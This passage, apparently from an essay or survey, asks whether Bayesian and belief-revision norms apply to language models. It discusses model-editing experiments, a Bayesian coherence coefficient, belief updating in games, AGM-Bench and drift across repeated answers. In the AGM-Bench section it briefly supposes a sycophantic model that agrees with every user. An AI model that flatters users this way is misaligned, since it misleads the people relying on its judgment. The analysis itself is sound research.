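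Current models respond to the quality of evidence to some extent. Hase and colleagues cite one study in which users persuaded chatbots of some false claims but not others, and another in which models judged retrieved documents by poor signs of trustworthiness. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave models evidence that varied in how informative and reliable it was. The models' confidence responded to true evidence much as Bayesian theory predicts, but they didn't follow the theory consistently. The norm could still apply to models despite these failures, since it applies to people, who also trust bad sources.

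Whether a model reasons before answering may also matter. *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, a discussion from the time of Claude 3, argues that a model's immediate answer typically reflects human answers in pretraining documents that suit the context and resemble the sources fine-tuning favored, rather than a weighing of evidence. When a model reasons step by step first, the reasoning is more likely to determine the answer. If that is right, norms on belief change apply more naturally to a model that works through a document at length than to one that answers immediately.

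### Whether the believer is the same before and after

If one person believes p and another later believes not-p, nobody has changed their mind. A norm on belief change applies only if the same believer exists before and after the change. If the believer is the virtual instance, it persists while the model reads a document within a conversation. On this view, the next conversation starts without the document and with a new believer, so no believer has lost a belief.

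If the believer is the model, it forgets each document when the conversation ends. Forgetting is a problem for conditionalization even in people. The encyclopedia describes Bill, who is certain one evening in 1989 that he is having spaghetti for dinner and has no idea a year later what he ate. An agent who conditionalizes never loses a certainty, so Bill violates the norm by forgetting, but he hardly seems irrational.

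Some philosophers respond to such cases by denying that any norm on belief change is fundamental. Their view, *time-slice Bayesianism*, holds that a person's credences should depend only on the evidence they have at the time. In one motivating case, a traveler goes to Shangri-La through the mountains after a coin lands heads. If it had landed tails, she would have gone by sea, and on arrival her memory would have been altered so that she remembered the mountains instead. She knows the setup, so when she arrives, her credence that she came through the mountains falls from 1 to 0.5. That seems reasonable, although it violates conditionalization.

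Time-slice Bayesianism suits language models unusually well. When a model's parameters are fixed, its probabilities for the next word depend on the text in its context, and it makes essentially no difference whether that text arrived all at once or over an hour. The model has no separate record of earlier credences to revise. A truth-trained model might therefore only need to give each claim the credence that its whole context supports. If it did so at every point in a conversation, its credences would also change correctly. But this still requires that text in the context can be evidence.

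### Editing a model of an invented world

In 2024, Hase and colleagues tested what happens when experimenters change a model's beliefs directly. They built an artificial world from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and added dependencies between facts. For example, a person's place of study affected what job they were likely to have. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about this world and pretrained an 83-million-parameter model on them. The model memorized over 90% of the 100,000 basic facts.

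They compared it with an exact Bayesian reasoner, a program that counted how often each fact appeared and calculated the probabilities that followed. To find the probability of a job, the reasoner averaged over the places where the person might have studied:

$$P(\text{job}) = \sum_{s} P(\text{job} \mid \text{studied at } s)\, P(\text{studied at } s)$$

Suppose 70% of graduates from an architecture school become architects, compared with 10% of graduates from elsewhere. If new evidence makes it 95% likely that someone attended the architecture school, the probability that this person is an architect is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.67.

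For each edit, Hase and colleagues made 40 small adjustments to the model's parameters so that it would complete one sentence differently. They gave the Bayesian reasoner just enough evidence to make the new fact at least 95% probable. The table covers the edits that should also have changed the answer to a related question about the same subject.

| Measure | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
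| Agreed with the reasoner on the edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| Agreed with the reasoner on the related fact | 97% | 1% |
| Average distance from the reasoner's probability for the related fact | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Average distance of a claim and its negation from a sum of 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

In one case they changed the university where Grace Stone Coates had studied to San Salvador University. In the artificial world, her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new university but did not change the occupation. When asked whether the sentence about her new university was true or false, it still did not treat the sentence as true.

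The 1% figure shows that the model failed to update its beliefs, not that its beliefs at any one time were incoherent. Someone can coherently believe that Coates went to a university whose graduates are mostly politicians and that she became a producer. The last row measures incoherence, and the model was almost as incoherent before the edits as after them. Hase and colleagues also tested "and" and "or", but they multiplied the probabilities of two claims as if the claims were independent, so the negation test is a better measure of incoherence.

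Developers had not fine-tuned this model for truth, so on Hofweber and colleagues' view no coherence norm applied to it. Its pretraining text was not selected for truth as a whole either. Up to four in ten of the sentences about a basic fact could be false, although the sentences with "and", "or" and "not" always had correct labels. The experiment therefore didn't show a model violating a norm that the experiment's designers thought applied to it. The results also give little support to Hofweber and colleagues' view that the model's probabilities tracked the incoherence of its text. Hase and colleagues report results for only one collection of text, so we can't tell from them how the model's coherence would change if the text were more or less coherent.

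The failed edits support the claim that editing is not a rational process. Hase and colleagues point out that pretraining and RLHF both use fixed data, so neither teaches a model to revise its beliefs as the world changes. There is little reason to expect a few more steps of next-token training to trigger that ability. Hase and colleagues also note that their small model lacked basic logical skills and that a larger one might do better.

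### The Bayesian coherence coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, studied how text in the context affects models whose parameters stay fixed. They used only pretrained models, from five families, with up to about 15 billion parameters. In one example, they measured the probability a model gave "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is", both with and without the remark "I prefer reading social observers" coming first. They also measured the probability it gave that remark after each name.

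For two options $c_1$ and $c_2$ and a piece of evidence x, Bayes' theorem implies that

$$\log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}$$

The left side is the update the model makes, and the right side is the update it should make. If the remark is four times as probable after "Jane Austen" as after "William Shakespeare", reading the remark should multiply the odds of Austen over Shakespeare by four. The *Bayesian coherence coefficient* is the correlation between the two sides across 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and earlier conversation.

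The coefficient ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion parameters, and it rose closely in line with the logarithm of model size. But because it is a correlation, it doesn't measure whether the updates are large enough, and a model that always moved half as far as it should could still score 1. On average, every model moved too little. Even for the Qwen model, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by four typically only about doubled them.

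Imran and colleagues measured the prior, the likelihood and the posterior in separate instances of the model. No single instance had a credence, received evidence and then revised that credence. If the believer is the model, the test is closer to a test of coherence at a single time than of belief change, because it checks whether the model's tendencies to respond to different texts fit together. If the believer is the virtual instance, the test compares the credences of different believers.

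The test can also be understood as comparing text in two orders. The prior and the likelihood together give the probability of the name followed by the remark, while the posterior concerns the remark followed by the name. A model does well if it favors the same pairings in both orders. The way models compute probabilities doesn't guarantee this, but people who like Austen will tend to express matching preferences whichever they mention first, so a better predictor of text should score higher. The improvement with scale shows that pretraining can produce responses that look increasingly Bayesian, but not that any norm applies to them.

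### Updating during one interaction

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) came closer to testing change over time by applying the same coefficient after each round of a game. In the simplest game, the opponent belonged to one of two types with different habits. If one type plays A 80% of the time and the other 40%, then seeing A should double the odds that the opponent is the first type. The experimenters asked the models for their beliefs about the opponent and also used linear probes to estimate those beliefs from the models' internal activity.

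In early rounds, the estimates from internal activity changed in a much more Bayesian way than the stated beliefs, but both became less Bayesian as play continued. The coefficient for the internal estimates fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the simplest game and by turn 3 in two more complex ones. In Llama 3.1 70B, early updates were about the right size and later ones were too small. The models still had the whole history of play in their context, but the probes could recover the opponent's first and latest moves more easily than those in between. A Bayesian would give equally informative moves the same weight whenever they occurred.

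The main models were instruction-tuned, but their base versions behaved similarly, so fine-tuning doesn't seem to explain the problem. Sobotka and colleagues caution that their probes may not detect belief in the philosophers' sense. A probe extracts the most accurate information it can from the model's activity, whether or not the model relies on it.

*AGM-Bench* tests revisions of full belief instead, using seven models and 2,400 artificial reasoning problems. The models usually accepted the new claim and stayed consistent, as Success and Consistency require, but they often changed more beliefs than necessary, including unrelated ones. After several successive revisions, they kept claims they should have withdrawn and withdrew claims that the new information didn't affect. Reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models, but got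 worse faster as revisions accumulated.

The high rate at which models satisfy Success is weak evidence that they are rational. Success is the most controversial of the six postulates, because a sensible person may refuse to believe a sufficiently implausible claim. A sycophantic model that agreed with every user would always satisfy it. In an artificial problem, a model may also only be supposing that the new claim is true, as a student does with the premises of a logic exercise.

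### Drifting without new evidence

A rational believer should not expect their credence to rise or fall on average. Before the test in the coding example, the agent's credence that the bug is in the file is 0.2. There is a 42% chance that the test will fail and raise the credence to about 0.43, and a 58% chance that it will pass and lower it to about 0.03. Weighted by their probabilities, these two credences average 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20, which is the credence the agent already has. A sequence of credences with this property is a *martingale*.

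In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this by having models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with their earlier answers in view. Those answers contain no new information about the question, so the model's probabilities should not move in a predictable direction. On common-sense questions, the average probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model five answers from separate conversations at the start removed most of the drift.

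A model that stops drifting may have settled on a worse answer than the one it started with. When Kim and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from a long run of its answers, without the five starting answers, its accuracy on the common-sense questions was 50%, compared with 78% when they asked it directly. Adding the five starting answers brought the long run's accuracy back up to 78%.

Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned two models to make their early probabilities match their later ones. This greatly reduced the drift, even on kinds of questions that weren't in the training data, and often improved calibration. But the training rewarded agreement with the model's later answers rather than with the truth, and they acknowledge that it can stabilize false beliefs as well as true ones. On Hofweber and colleagues' account, such training makes a model's successive answers more consistent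 but gives it no new reason to be coherent.
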